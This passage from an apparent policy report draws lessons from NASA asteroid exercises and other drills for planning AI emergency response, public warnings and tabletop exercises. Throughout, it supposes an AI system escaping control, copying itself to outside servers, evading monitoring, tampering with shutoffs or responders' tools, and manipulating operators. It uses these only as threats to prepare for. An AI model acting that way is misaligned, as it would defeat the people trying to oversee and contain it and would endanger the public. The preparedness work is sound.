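Evidence that would clear up the suspicion might be too sensitive to share. The records of an escaped AI system could reveal its capabilities, which software flaw it used and how it avoided its developer's monitoring. Planetary defense has a mild version of this problem. In 2024 a US Space Command official said the military might have relevant information about an asteroid but still needed to work out how to share it with other agencies. The official also warned that a lack of transparency could breed paranoia.

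Responders could send other countries a useful warning without revealing how the AI model worked. The warning could list the network addresses the system was using, describe the files it left behind and explain how to block it. Even this might expose a software flaw that other countries could exploit, so the sender might want to give the software's maker a few hours to fix it first.

### When a shared threat is enough

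The main reason to expect cooperation is that an AI system outside anyone's control threatens every country, including the one that built it. For this reason, an AI emergency could unite governments more than an asteroid does, because countries outside an asteroid's risk corridor are mostly safe. Participants in the 2024 exercise did point out, however, that an impact could still disrupt those countries' financial markets.

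But the developer's home country may pay for a warning that mostly benefits others. Suppose an AI system would cause $100 billion of damage worldwide if it spread, and an immediate warning would cut the chance of that from 20% to 5%. The warning would prevent $15 billion of damage on average. If it cost the home country $5 billion in lost business and exposed secrets, the country would gain from warning others only if it expected to suffer more than a third of the damage. If a more limited notice worked just as well but cost only $1 billion, the threshold would fall to about 7%.

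A government has the least incentive to warn other countries at the beginning of an incident. If it saw only a 1% chance of the system spreading, it would expect at most $1 billion of damage, so it would not accept a $5 billion cost for disclosure even if all the damage fell at home. It would become more willing to warn others as it lost confidence in containing the system, but by then the warning might be much less effective.

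The shared-threat argument is therefore strongest when governments accept that nobody controls the AI system, that it can cross borders, that its home country cannot contain it alone, and that it is dangerous. In September, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. The argument applies reasonably well to misuse by criminals or terrorists whom no government protects, but it fails if one country expects to benefit from an attack on another.

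### Can assessment stay separate from decisions?

For asteroids, separating assessment from decisions works partly because other countries can check the published observations themselves instead of having to trust NASA. Governments also give up no authority by joining IAWN or SMPAG, since neither can order them to do anything. But 2024 YR4 was an easy test of this arrangement, because the threat disappeared before countries had to argue about whose territory an impact point might cross.

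An AI warning body could also leave every decision to governments, but its ability to check the facts would depend on where the evidence was. Once a system was running on servers in several countries, each country could examine its own records and a joint technical team could compare them. Assessment could probably stay separate from governments' decisions in that case, because a government that misrepresented the evidence would risk being contradicted by the others. While the incident remained inside one company's data center, the team would depend on records that the company or its home government chose to release. Countries that suspected a cover-up would then have little reason to accept the team's conclusions.

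Such a body would face the most pressure over assigning blame. It should probably limit its warnings to what the system is doing, where it has spread and how to stop it, and leave governments to determine who is responsible. This information would be enough to begin containing a system that had escaped control. If someone had used the system in an attack, governments would also want to know quickly who was behind it, and they would probably rely on their own intelligence agencies to find out.

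## Telling the public what is known and unknown

Governments have to inform people who may be in danger, often before anyone knows how serious the danger is. Participants in the 2022 and 2024 asteroid exercises largely agreed on how to do this. Some of their advice assumes that the public already trusts NASA and that the threat cannot respond to what the public is told.

### Updates on a fixed schedule

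Participants in a 2022 planetary defense tabletop exercise recommended frequent public updates on what officials know, what they don't know and when they expect to learn more. NASA advises giving updates on schedule even when there is no news, to limit false information and panic.

The UK Space Agency announces the date and time of its next update when a satellite is about to fall out of orbit, according to NASA. In 2024, an ESA official wanted reports that were "boring but consistent", because people would lose interest even in a dangerous asteroid over 14 years.

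NASA also learned from the COVID-19 pandemic that officials who sound too sure lose credibility when new evidence changes their message. It is therefore safer to say "we have found no damage so far" than "there is no danger".

Participants found it hard to balance speed and accuracy. A National Space Council official warned that the White House could never retract its first message, and a lawyer wanted to review every statement before release. Another participant thought officials would have to speak early, "probably earlier than the scientists and lawyers are comfortable with".

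NASA proposed preparing holding statements, short texts that acknowledge a problem and promise more information. It recommended templates for a long warning, a short warning and an impact without warning. Lawyers could approve the wording in advance, and staff would only have to add the facts. Nine months after the exercise, though, NASA staff still needed permission to summarize figures about asteroid 2024 YR4 that were already public.

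### Why responders expected a better forecast

The damage estimate stayed poor until radar could measure the asteroid's size, six days before impact. North Carolina's emergency managers had expected the asteroid forecast to improve steadily, as hurricane forecasts usually do. *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* (MIT News, 2005) compares asteroid tracking to hurricane forecasting, which works for the asteroid's path but is misleading about its size.

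NASA concluded that it should test ways of explaining future uncertainty. In this case, officials could have announced in June that radar would measure the asteroid around 10 August and that the damage estimate would probably not improve much before then. Familiar comparisons could mislead people about AI too. If officials compared an escaped AI system to a computer virus, people might expect a software update to fix it.

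### "T.X. Asteroid" and other invented falsehoods

The organizers of the 2022 exercise included false information in every stage. Scientific American's *NASA Asteroid Threat Practice Drill Shows We're Not Ready* describes inaccurate news stories and "asteroid deniers" who called the threat fake. August Vernon, the local emergency management director, recalled hearing that 20% of residents, about 200,000 people, would refuse to evacuate, some because they thought the government was lying. That figure was an assumption in the discussion, so it is not evidence of how many people would really stay.

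The invented expert "T.X. Asteroid" gave interviews about the supposed toxic material from space. When facilitators asked whom people would believe instead, participants could not name one person. They thought the best choice would depend on the community and would probably be someone residents already knew.

They had earlier chosen NASA as the first speaker because it is widely seen as credible. The two answers are compatible, because NASA can explain whether an asteroid will hit, while a familiar local figure may be better at persuading a family to leave home. In 2024 a FEMA official similarly distinguished government spokespeople from trusted people such as religious leaders. NASA had already worked with churches to spread advice on watching solar eclipses safely.

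During the 2024 exercise, ESA described a real case from 2023, when a short delay in correcting an error let malicious users spread alarm with the hashtag "#citykiller". The agency published the correct information, explained the delay and kept responding until the posts died down. FEMA monitors social media but answers only rumors that could threaten safety or its own work.

A NASA official suggested "pre-bunking", or correcting likely misconceptions before they spread. For instance, NASA could have explained before the impact what an airburst might leave behind, while admitting that it did not know the asteroid's composition. But NASA found only "nascent strategies" against misinformation in 2022, and it had not refined them by the 2024 exercise.

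AI planners should make the false-expert inject harder to handle. T.X. Asteroid was obviously a fraud, but many people who contradicted the government in an AI emergency would be real experts. Officials who treated them all as spreading misinformation would deserve to lose trust. An exercise could include an impostor and a respected researcher who thinks the official assessment is wrong. It could also include a fake recording of an official, since attackers or an AI system might produce one.

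### The exercise becomes false news

The organizers presented the 2024 exercise's findings at a press conference that June. Live Science's *No, NASA hasn't warned of an impending asteroid strike in 2038* reports that later headlines in The Times of India and NDTV News suggested the threat was real. The Daily Mail and The Register suggested the exercise had shown that the world was badly prepared. KGTV's *Fact or fiction NASA warning of huge asteroid strike in 2038* found posts on X and Facebook that presented the fictional 72% chance of impact as a NASA warning.

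The first kind of headline was false. The second exaggerated a real finding, since NASA had identified gaps, including a limited ability to launch a spacecraft quickly. On the feedback forms, 19% of respondents disagreed that readiness for space missions was adequate. The rest did not necessarily think it was adequate, because they could also choose a neutral answer.

Live Science wrongly reported that the asteroid could kill between 1,000 and 10 million people. NASA estimated that an impact would affect between zero and 20 million. Participants had warned during the exercise that people might confuse "affected" with "killed".

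A leaked AI scenario could cause more trouble than a leaked asteroid scenario, because readers can check NASA's public list of asteroid threats but can't inspect an AI company's servers. Organizers should use a fictional company and prepare a public explanation of the exercise before it starts.

### The Torino scale

The Torino scale combines the probability of an impact with the energy the impact would release. Richard Binzel, an MIT astronomer, created it, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. Its levels now have these headings:

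| Levels | Color | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No hazard |
| 1 | Green | Normal |
| 2–4 | Yellow | Meriting attention by astronomers |
| 5–7 | Orange | Threatening |
| 8–10 | Red | Certain collisions |

The Torino scale's original heading for levels 2 to 4 was "meriting concern". Binzel told MIT News that critics thought the scale was scaring people, the opposite of its purpose. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object program, thought the warnings also hurt NASA's credibility, according to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*. People saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. The revision announced in 2005 changed the descriptions but not the calculations. It also emphasized that further observations would almost always lower an asteroid's rating to level 0.

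Before the revision, Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, criticized the scale for not telling different groups what to do. Its description of level 1 called for careful monitoring, which was a job for astronomers. They preferred the UV index's approach of pairing each number with advice on avoiding sunburn.

Using a second risk scale can confuse the public. In July 2002, asteroid 2002 NT7 was near the boundary between levels 0 and 1 on the Torino scale, so the public had no reason to worry. But it was also the first asteroid with a positive score on the Palermo scale, which specialists had introduced a year earlier. Some news outlets treated this as a milestone and alarmed their audiences.

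Mulligan and Chapman judged news coverage as specialists and did not test readers. There appears to be little published research on how ordinary people interpret a Torino level. People also have few chances to learn the scale from experience, whereas Californians can learn earthquake magnitudes that way. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), only two asteroids had risen above level 1 before 2024: Apophis, at level 4 in 2004, and 2004 VD17, at level 2 in 2006.

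When asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, the level's heading implied that only astronomers needed to pay attention. Readers who saw only the heading would have missed the full description, which also calls for public attention if the encounter is less than ten years away, as this one was. IAWN's *Supporting Documents* includes a graduate student's proposal for a different scale, which many people reportedly consider more useful to the public.

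### Experiments on uncertain numbers

Officials sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce public trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range.

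In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked participants to decide whether to pay for salting roads before a cold night. Those who saw uncertainty estimates made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. Advice alone did not help, but estimates and advice together produced the best results. This supports giving people both a number and advice on what to do. The Torino scale gives most people only a number.

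Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numbers. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that people in 24 countries tended to read such words as closer to 50% than climate scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words reduced this misreading.

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. Weather forecasters can also check their probabilities against long records, while an estimated 14% chance of an AI escape may rest on little more than judgment. Officials should publish such an estimate only if they can explain where it came from, and otherwise admit that they have no reliable estimate.

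### Do people panic?

Disaster research gives officials little reason to keep quiet for fear of panic. In *The nature of collective resilience*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) analyzed accounts from witnesses and more than 90 survivors of the 2005 London bombings. Selfish behavior was rare and helping was much more common, even though many survivors still felt in danger.

An older experiment suggests that competition can be more dangerous in a crowd than fear. In *Non-adaptive group behavior* (1951), Mintz asked groups to pull cones out of a bottle whose neck let through only one at a time. Jams often formed when individuals could win or lose small sums, but not when the group treated it as a shared task, even if accomplices shouted to create excitement. The stakes were trivial, so this is weak evidence about disasters.

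An AI emergency could create that kind of competition. If people heard that an AI system had entered banking networks, each of them might sensibly withdraw cash early, and the combined withdrawals might be disastrous for the banks. Officials should therefore explain how they will protect deposits and supplies, not just tell people to stay calm. They should also expect fraud. In the 2024 exercise, a Homeland Security official predicted that criminals would sell "asteroid insurance".

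### Severity scales for AI incidents

No AI scale is as well established as the Torino scale. The proposed scales measure different things, and some were meant for researchers or responders. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates hazards, which could plausibly cause harm, from incidents, which have caused it. The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, introduced in 2016, rates cyberattacks by their likely effect on public safety, the economy and other national interests.

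| Scale | Levels | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Three degrees | How severe and persistent the harm is |
| Gruetzemacher | Classes 0 to 2 | How drastic a response the incident justifies |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 0 to 5 | How widespread dangerous behavior is across AI systems |
| Chinese guidelines | Four levels | How severe an incident at a generative AI service is |
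| OECD | Hazard, incident and disaster, with "serious" grades | Whether harm is possible or has happened, and how bad it is |
| US cyber schema | 0 to 5 | How likely an attack is to harm the country, and how badly |

Scales for rating AI incidents could easily cause the same kind of confusion as the asteroid 2002 NT7. On one scale, "Level 3" means a consistent pattern of dangerous behavior, while on another it means a likely, demonstrable effect on the country. Gruetzemacher's Class 0 sounds harmless but can include shutting down a data center.

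A suspected loss of control is especially hard to rate. The Torino scale can rate an unlikely impact because it includes probability. Most of the AI scales require responders to know what the system has done or what response is justified. The OECD's "serious hazard" label would fit a suspected escape, but the public could not tell from it how likely the escape is.

The cyber schema is the best starting point for incidents of misuse because officials already use it and it includes likelihood. For a suspected loss of control, plain descriptions would probably work better at first than a number. People need to know whether anyone has confirmed the escape, whether the system is contained, which services are affected and what to do. If governments later adopt a common scale, they should attach advice for households, hospitals and businesses to each level and test it on ordinary readers.

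### Who should speak first about AI?

NASA could speak first about an asteroid because it had technical knowledge, a good reputation and no responsibility for the threat. Officials in the exercise reasonably judged that people would trust it, though this was their opinion rather than a survey finding. No US organization clearly has all three advantages for AI.

The developer could speak soonest, and it should describe what its system did and how its engineers have responded. Because it has a stake in the outcome, its reassurances would carry little weight unless someone else had seen the records.

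The White House could reach everyone, but its officials disagree about how dangerous AI is. If one called an incident catastrophic and another called it hype, people would probably believe whichever one they already supported. Outside evaluators are more independent, but most people have never heard of them.

In the United States, CISA is probably the best agency to speak first. It already warns the public about cyberattacks and could give practical advice without settling the larger argument about AI. A named company engineer could explain the technical facts, and an evaluator could state which records it had checked. Officials who disagreed about the risk could approve a shared list of observed facts, then publish their estimates separately and explain why they differ. If hospitals or the power supply failed, local emergency managers should take over most of the public advice.

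All of these speakers have to build trust before an emergency. NASA and ESA regularly publish information about harmless asteroids passing Earth, partly so that people will recognize them as reliable sources when a real threat appears. CISA could do the same with a monthly bulletin on minor AI incidents, including false alarms.

### What an attacker or an AI system could learn

Astronomers once debated whether to keep possible asteroid impacts secret. According to MIT News, a working group decided overwhelmingly in favor of openness. Publishing an asteroid's orbit does not make an impact more likely.

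Criminals can read press releases, and an escaped AI system with internet access might too. If officials announced that they would isolate a data center at six o'clock, the system could leave before then. Even confirming that investigators had noticed something might prompt an attacker to delete evidence.

In the earlier example, isolating the data center had a 50% chance of averting a $10 billion loss. Suppose a public statement would alert the system and cut that chance to 40%. If the escape was real, the statement would add $1 billion to the expected loss, so it would be worthwhile only if it helped people and businesses avoid more than $1 billion in other losses. The probability of a real escape matters to this comparison only because the statement would alarm people needlessly if there was no escape.

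Officials can often warn the public without revealing sensitive details. They could say which services may fail and how to prepare, while withholding the planned time of a shutdown, the investigators' methods and any unfixed software flaws. They could share those details privately with hospitals and other organizations that need them, preferably through a channel the AI system cannot monitor.

Someone outside the company should approve any secrecy and set a time limit on it, because the company could otherwise call any embarrassing fact a security risk. Officials should not publish false information to mislead the AI system, since it would mislead everyone else too. A fixed update schedule also helps protect sensitive information, because the timing of a bulletin reveals little if one appears every four hours whether or not there is news.

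### A sample holding statement

CISA might issue this statement about a suspected loss of control at a fictional company, Larkfield AI:

> **Suspected AI incident, 2:30 p.m. Eastern time.** Larkfield AI has told us that one of its AI systems may have copied itself to computers outside the company. We have not confirmed this. We know that the system connected to outside computers without permission and that Larkfield AI has stopped it on the company's machines. We have no reports of injuries or of disruption to hospitals, banks, power or water. We do not know whether a copy is running elsewhere or what it could do, and we do not yet have a reliable estimate of how likely this is. You do not need to change your plans now. Be suspicious of urgent requests for money or passwords, even in a familiar voice, and call back on a number you already have. We are withholding some technical details that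 could make the system harder to stop. We will correct any mistakes on this page and post an update here at 6:30 p.m., even if we have nothing new.

The statement reports no known disruption but does not rule out future disruption. It also omits when investigators expect their evidence, because the system might use that information. Asteroid announcements normally include when new observations are due, but people still know when they will hear more.

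CISA would need to change the advice for a misuse case. If criminals were using an AI model to attack hospitals, for example, the statement should name the hospitals that had stopped accepting patients and tell people where to go instead. It could leave out the model's name until the developer had suspended the attackers' accounts, so that other criminals would not rush to copy them.

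## Whether exercises improve readiness

All of this advice, from alert thresholds to holding statements, rests on the assumption that people respond better to an emergency if they have rehearsed one. Outsiders can partly check this for the asteroid exercises, because NASA published the problems it found in 2022 and reported on each of them two years later.

### The 11 gaps of 2022, two years later

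This is what NASA reported in 2024 about the 11 gaps:

| Gap found in 2022 | Progress by 2024 |
|---|---|
| Finding and studying asteroids earlier | Space telescope on track to launch in late 2027, and a new observatory due to start work in 2025 |
| Radar images of small, fast asteroids | Still a gap; upgrades under study |
| Launching a reconnaissance mission quickly | Three workshops and a report |
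| Government and public unfamiliar with the threat | More awareness after the DART mission, some small impacts and Hollywood films |
| Countering misinformation | Strategy not refined |
| Visuals that only experts could explain | New approach to visuals, with an interactive dashboard |
| Slow, overly technical public data on fireballs | Discussions about getting the data faster |
| Too few people able to model orbits and damage | More staff trained to run the damage models |
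| Limited knowledge of the incident management system | Quick review still recommended |
| Legal questions about nuclear devices | Conference panel and a legal report |
| Uncertainty about using a nuclear missile at the last minute | Study completed |

Only the entries on visuals, damage modelers and the nuclear missile describe completed work on the problem itself. Most of the others describe studies or meetings, or report nothing new.

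Some of the progress also had little to do with the 2022 exercise. The space telescope will speed up the search for mid-sized asteroids, but SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) traces that search to a law Congress passed in 2005. DART launched three months before the exercise. NASA also counts as progress a legal report dated April 2020 in NASA's footnote, almost two years before the exercise. NASA says the 2022 findings led to "investments and actions" on some gaps, but doesn't say which.

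The completed work was fairly cheap, and NASA could arrange it without waiting for Congress or another agency. A new radar would cost far more. But cost can't explain everything on the list. A short course on incident management costs almost nothing, and scientists still hadn't taken one, perhaps because it was nobody's job to organize it.

### The 13 gaps of 2024

The 2024 exercise produced 13 gaps, which fall into five groups:

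- Mission decisions: SMPAG's role, the process for choosing missions, the risk that leaders will accept, and the timing of decision points.
- Spacecraft: the limited ability to launch reconnaissance quickly, the single test so far of a way to prevent an impact, and the undefined role of commercial companies.
- Law: unresolved legal and policy questions, including those about nuclear devices.
- Public information: coordinating messages between countries, and preparing them in advance.
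- Long-term planning: keeping up the effort for 14 years, the lack of an international body for disaster preparation, and timetables that depend on one another.

NASA acknowledges that two of these, rapid reconnaissance and the legal questions, repeat gaps from 2022. Most of the others are new because participants faced new questions. The 2022 scenario gave only six months' warning, so participants didn't have to consider how to sustain a plan through several presidencies.

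The 2024 list omits radar, which NASA still considered a gap, and misinformation, which participants discussed at length. A problem can therefore disappear from the list before it is solved, and planners who read only the latest report would miss it.

The number of gaps an exercise identifies is not a useful score, because it depends on how they are counted. NASA listed 11 gaps in its first summary of the 2024 exercise and 13 in the full report, after adding one about commercial companies and turning a note about nuclear law into a separate gap. SpacePolicyOnline counted ten in the same summary.

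NASA promised that the full report would come with an improvement plan, but the published report has no chapter or appendix containing one. NASA last checked its progress as part of a new exercise, and there doesn't appear to have been one since 2024.

### Feeling prepared and being prepared

Of the participants who returned the closing form in 2024, 91% agreed that they were better prepared for the challenges the exercise had covered. About 95 people attended, but each feedback form received only 41 responses on average. If 41 people returned the closing form, about 37 of them felt better prepared, and the share of all attendees who felt that way could be anywhere from 39% to 96%, depending on what the others thought. Some of those who didn't return a form may have been staff and briefers who weren't expected to.

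The 19% who disagreed that readiness for space missions was adequate would be about eight people. NASA cites this figure as underscoring an "urgent need" for rapid reconnaissance. The need may well be urgent, but the time it takes to build a spacecraft is much better evidence for it than so few responses.

Even a complete set of feedback forms would reveal little about performance. People filled them in at the end of two interesting days as guests of the organizers, and nobody had tested their knowledge beforehand. They might also forget most of what they learned within a year. A useful exercise can even lower participants' confidence. An official who discovers that her agency has no procedure for an asteroid warning has learned something valuable, but may go home feeling less prepared.

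*Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes a study that used better measures. Syahirul Alim and colleagues tested participants' knowledge before and after disaster training, scored their skills against a checklist during exercises, and interviewed them. NASA could have done a small version of this in 2024 by asking participants on arrival who decides on a deflection mission. Some would have wrongly answered SMPAG. Asking them again six months later would have shown whether the correction had lasted.

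### Research on later performance

Most research on whether exercises work comes from health care, where emergencies are common enough to study. Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013) found in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* that hospitals that exercised frequently performed better than those that exercised less. Hospital size, years of preparedness experience and the number of recent training sessions staff had attended made no difference. This suggests that people learn something from working through a scenario that they don't learn in a classroom.

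However, the hospitals were not randomly assigned to hold more or fewer exercises. A well-managed hospital might hold more exercises and also perform better for other reasons, such as having enough staff.

*Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and Allana, 2023) concludes that there is "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response. That certainty is hard to reconcile with its other conclusion, that exercises need more rigorous evaluation. The review covered 29 articles, according to Evidence Aid's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness*, and included full-scale exercises as well as tabletop ones. A favorable result from a full-scale exercise, such as one in which a hospital moves real patients, is weak evidence that a tabletop discussion among officials improves readiness.

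*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* distinguishes two benefits of exercises. Individuals learn the plans by practicing them, and organizations discover gaps in their plans, training and resources. Tabletop exercises probably help organizations more than individuals. Staff don't get faster at isolating a data center by describing how to do it, but they can discover during the discussion that no one on the night shift has permission to isolate it.

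According to *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, publications on public health exercises stalled during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic should have been a chance to compare rehearsals with a real emergency.

AI planners could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. Suppose 20 state governments want to take part in an AI exercise, but the organizers can only handle ten this year. They could choose the ten by lottery, send all 20 an unannounced practice alert six months later, and compare how long the two groups take to get it to the right person. Twenty states is a small sample, but a large difference between the groups would be more convincing than feedback forms.

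### Two exercises before COVID-19

An exercise's findings can go unaddressed for years. In October 2016, more than 900 people in the UK took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons. Work on more than half of these was still unfinished in 2020, according to evidence heard by the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19. Many of the staff had been moved to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

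The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In its scenario, a new flu virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and they found that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. Both problems came up again in 2020. The draft report was dated October 2019, about two months before the first known COVID-19 cases, so US officials had almost no time to act on it, whereas UK officials had had three years after their own exercise.

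The exercises found real weaknesses, but the follow-up failed, particularly in the UK. Once the after-action report is written, each finding still needs an owner, a deadline and funding, and work on it has to continue when the next crisis pulls staff away.

Acting on every lesson from Cygnus might still not have been enough, because the exercise simulated a flu pandemic and COVID-19 was not flu. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. AI planners could make the same mistake if they repeatedly rehearse one kind of escape, such as a system copying itself to outside servers, and the real incident involves a system that stays where it is and manipulates its operators.

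### Do exercises exaggerate the threat?

An exercise can also influence policy without improving anyone's readiness. Lawson, writing about the AI companies' private rehearsals on the basis of Axios's report, argues that catastrophe scenarios follow a familiar script. The writers treat the disaster as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and predict that Washington will act only afterward, unless the scenario frightens officials into acting sooner. Journalists, he says, then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that such serious people wouldn't rehearse something unlikely.

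Lawson compares the companies' scenarios to marketing aimed at Congress. One of his historical examples is a 1996 RAND study that used a fictional scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's own neighbors. The study was meant to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, decide which cybersecurity research to fund. Lawson points out that in the current war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

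The best reply is that holding an exercise doesn't imply anything about how likely the emergency is, just as a fire drill isn't evidence that the building will burn down. If officials discover during an exercise that nobody has the phone number of a company's security team, that gap exists whether the chance of an emergency is 10% or 0.1%. Lawson partly accepts this. He thinks contingency planning is important and that not every exercise amounts to people "telling each other ghost stories".

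This reply works for findings about procedures but much less well for requests for money or new laws, because their value depends on how likely the emergency is. Astronomers can estimate the likelihood of an asteroid impact from sky surveys, without any exercise. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, so people can easily treat a vivid scenario as a substitute. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 are better evidence than any scenario, although none of them caused a catastrophe.

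Lawson's criticism could also apply to NASA. Its 2024 report recommends more reconnaissance capability and more test flights, and APL, the laboratory that ran the exercise, also built the DART spacecraft. But NASA notes that many of the recommendations echo earlier documents, including a National Academies report, so they don't depend on the fictional asteroid. AI planners can also check whether a proposal has support outside the exercise. If the only argument for a new power or budget is that players wanted it during an exercise, someone should separately estimate how likely the emergency is before the proposal is approved.

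### Publishing the results

NASA put its slides, summary and full report online and invited reporters to a briefing on the summary that June (NASA, 2024). Misleading headlines followed, but outsiders could also notice what the exercise had missed. According to SpacePolicyOnline, Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defense officer, said at the briefing that the "largest gap" was not knowing about all the asteroids that could pose a threat. That isn't one of the 13 gaps, and the exercise could hardly have revealed it, because the scenario began with an asteroid astronomers had already found.

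Publication also makes it harder to forget a finding. Anyone can compare NASA's 2022 and 2024 lists and ask about the radar. The British government published the Cygnus report only in October 2020, months after The Guardian obtained a copy. The public learned about Crimson Contagion's findings when The New York Times reported on the draft in March 2020. If both reports had been published earlier, members of Parliament and Congress could have asked about masks, though this might not have increased the supply.

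AI companies release far less about their rehearsals, and they have some good reasons for keeping the details private:

- A list of the systems that failed would tell criminals where to attack, and a record of how long defenders took to respond would tell them how much time they have.
- A published containment plan could end up in the training data of the AI systems it is meant to contain.
- Employees might speak less freely.

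NASA has less to hide, but it has also withheld some information. It reports that APL finished the study of stopping an asteroid with a nuclear missile, but gives none of the results.

None of these reasons justifies withholding everything. A company could say that it had found nine gaps, fixed five and set dates for fixing the other four, without describing any of them. These counts are easy to manipulate, so someone independent would need to check them against the full report. For government exercises, this could be a congressional committee or an inspector general. A company could use an outside evaluator, if it can't stop the evaluator from announcing that the fix for a serious gap is overdue.

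Common measures would make short public statements more useful. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary by Kathy Hsu, proposes shared exercise criteria so that agencies and critical infrastructure operators can prove they can act together on a warning. One criterion might be the time between an alert and the isolation of an affected network. Attackers could use the exact figure, but a company could safely publish whether it met a target an independent evaluator considered adequate and whether it improved on the previous year.

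## Designing an exercise for loss of control or misuse

An AI emergency would probably involve four difficulties that asteroid exercises leave out: a threat that reacts to what officials do, tampering with their email, uncertainty about who is responsible, and very short warning. The shortest warning in the US asteroid series was about a month. Organizers of cyber and military exercises have techniques for rehearsing all four difficulties, and some of their mistakes in using them are instructive.

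### An opponent who reacts

Locked Shields is one of the largest current exercises with an opponent team, which attacks in real time (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). A NATO cyber defense center in Estonia, the CCDCOE, runs it every year. In April 2026, 16 teams defended the power grids, 5G networks and other systems of an invented country against about 8,000 attacks in two days, according to the CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The teams also had to deal with legal questions and public statements.

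Like Locked Shields, a tabletop exercise can include an opposing team, but it doesn't need the real computer systems that Locked Shields uses. The opposing team sits in another room, hears each decision and chooses its next move from a list agreed beforehand.

The organizers must also be willing to let the opponent win. The organizers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US military exercise, were not. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led 90 people playing a hostile country in the Gulf against a US team of 350. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes how Van Riper attacked first and sank 19 American ships in about ten minutes. The organizers refloated the ships because real troops were waiting to practice a landing and were available for only 36 hours. They later forbade Van Riper's forces to shoot at the transport aircraft. In its final report, the military admitted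 that the organizers had eventually scripted the outcome.

Van Riper adds in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (US Department of Defense, 2002) that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, a number they based on how many ships the US team needed to continue. Partway through, the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's staff, and after that the US team no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy".

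Van Riper already doubted the military ideas being tested, so his account is not neutral. Refloating the ships was also defensible, since the troops would otherwise have missed their training. But senior officers then announced that the exercise had validated every major concept, though a scripted victory could not validate them. Organizers of AI exercises should end the run when the opponent wins, record how it won, and openly restart from an earlier point. Someone other than the sponsor should settle disputes about what the opponent may do.

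### Tools that fail or give wrong answers

Taiwan slowed mobile internet during its annual military drills in August 2026 to test how civilians would communicate if bandwidth became scarce. Lee (2026), in *Taiwan launches major war games to test command flexibility*, reports that the drills, which critics had called too staged, had never included this before. Junior officers also had to repeat their orders back to their commanders. AI incident responders could likewise repeat back a shutdown order they receive over a bad phone line.

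Communication was also a concern in GridEx, a North American exercise for the power industry. After the November 2025 exercise, its organizers concluded that grid coordinators and the industry's national council needed better ways to stay in touch during a large emergency, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*.

If an AI system or an attacker has access to the responders' computers, a tool that appears to work but gives wrong answers is a greater danger than a slow connection, because players may not notice the fault. Facilitators can simulate this on paper, for example by letting players rely on a set of log summaries for an hour and then announcing that an AI assistant built on the suspect model wrote them. Players would have to work out which decisions depended on the summaries and how to check them by other means.

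The tool for stopping the AI system may fail too. Gruetzemacher recommends designing automatic shutoffs so that tampering with them disconnects the system. In one inject, facilitators could tell players that the shutoff isn't responding and ask who can get to the building.

Organizers who teach players to distrust messages need a separate phone line and a code word for real emergencies, because a player might otherwise ignore a genuine fire alarm.

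### Doubt about what is happening and who caused it

Conflicting reports can make players unsure whether there is an emergency at all. In Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise held in June 1997, a National Security Agency team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban attackers. The team used commonly available tools to get into Defense Department networks and seriously disrupt military command systems (Martelle, *Eligible Receiver 97*, 2018). A Marine general who observed the exercise noted that it was hard to tell crimes from directed attacks, which made it hard to decide whether the military or the police should respond.

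The same problem soon arose in a real incident. In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the break-ins to teenagers in California and Israel. According to slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the case, known as Solar Sunrise, confirmed the exercise's findings, including unresolved legal issues and the lack of an effective warning system. The Joint Chiefs had sponsored the exercise and had an interest in its success, but confirmation from a real incident is still better evidence than a feedback form.

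Uncertainty takes a lot of staff to simulate. In Millennium Challenge, Van Riper's side wanted to leave it unclear whether its commander was following the political leader's orders. The controllers kept this out of the exercise for the first two days because the US side had too few people from civilian agencies to deal with it. In an AI exercise, players who receive two conflicting reports will immediately call both sources, so somebody has to play each source and know how that source would answer.

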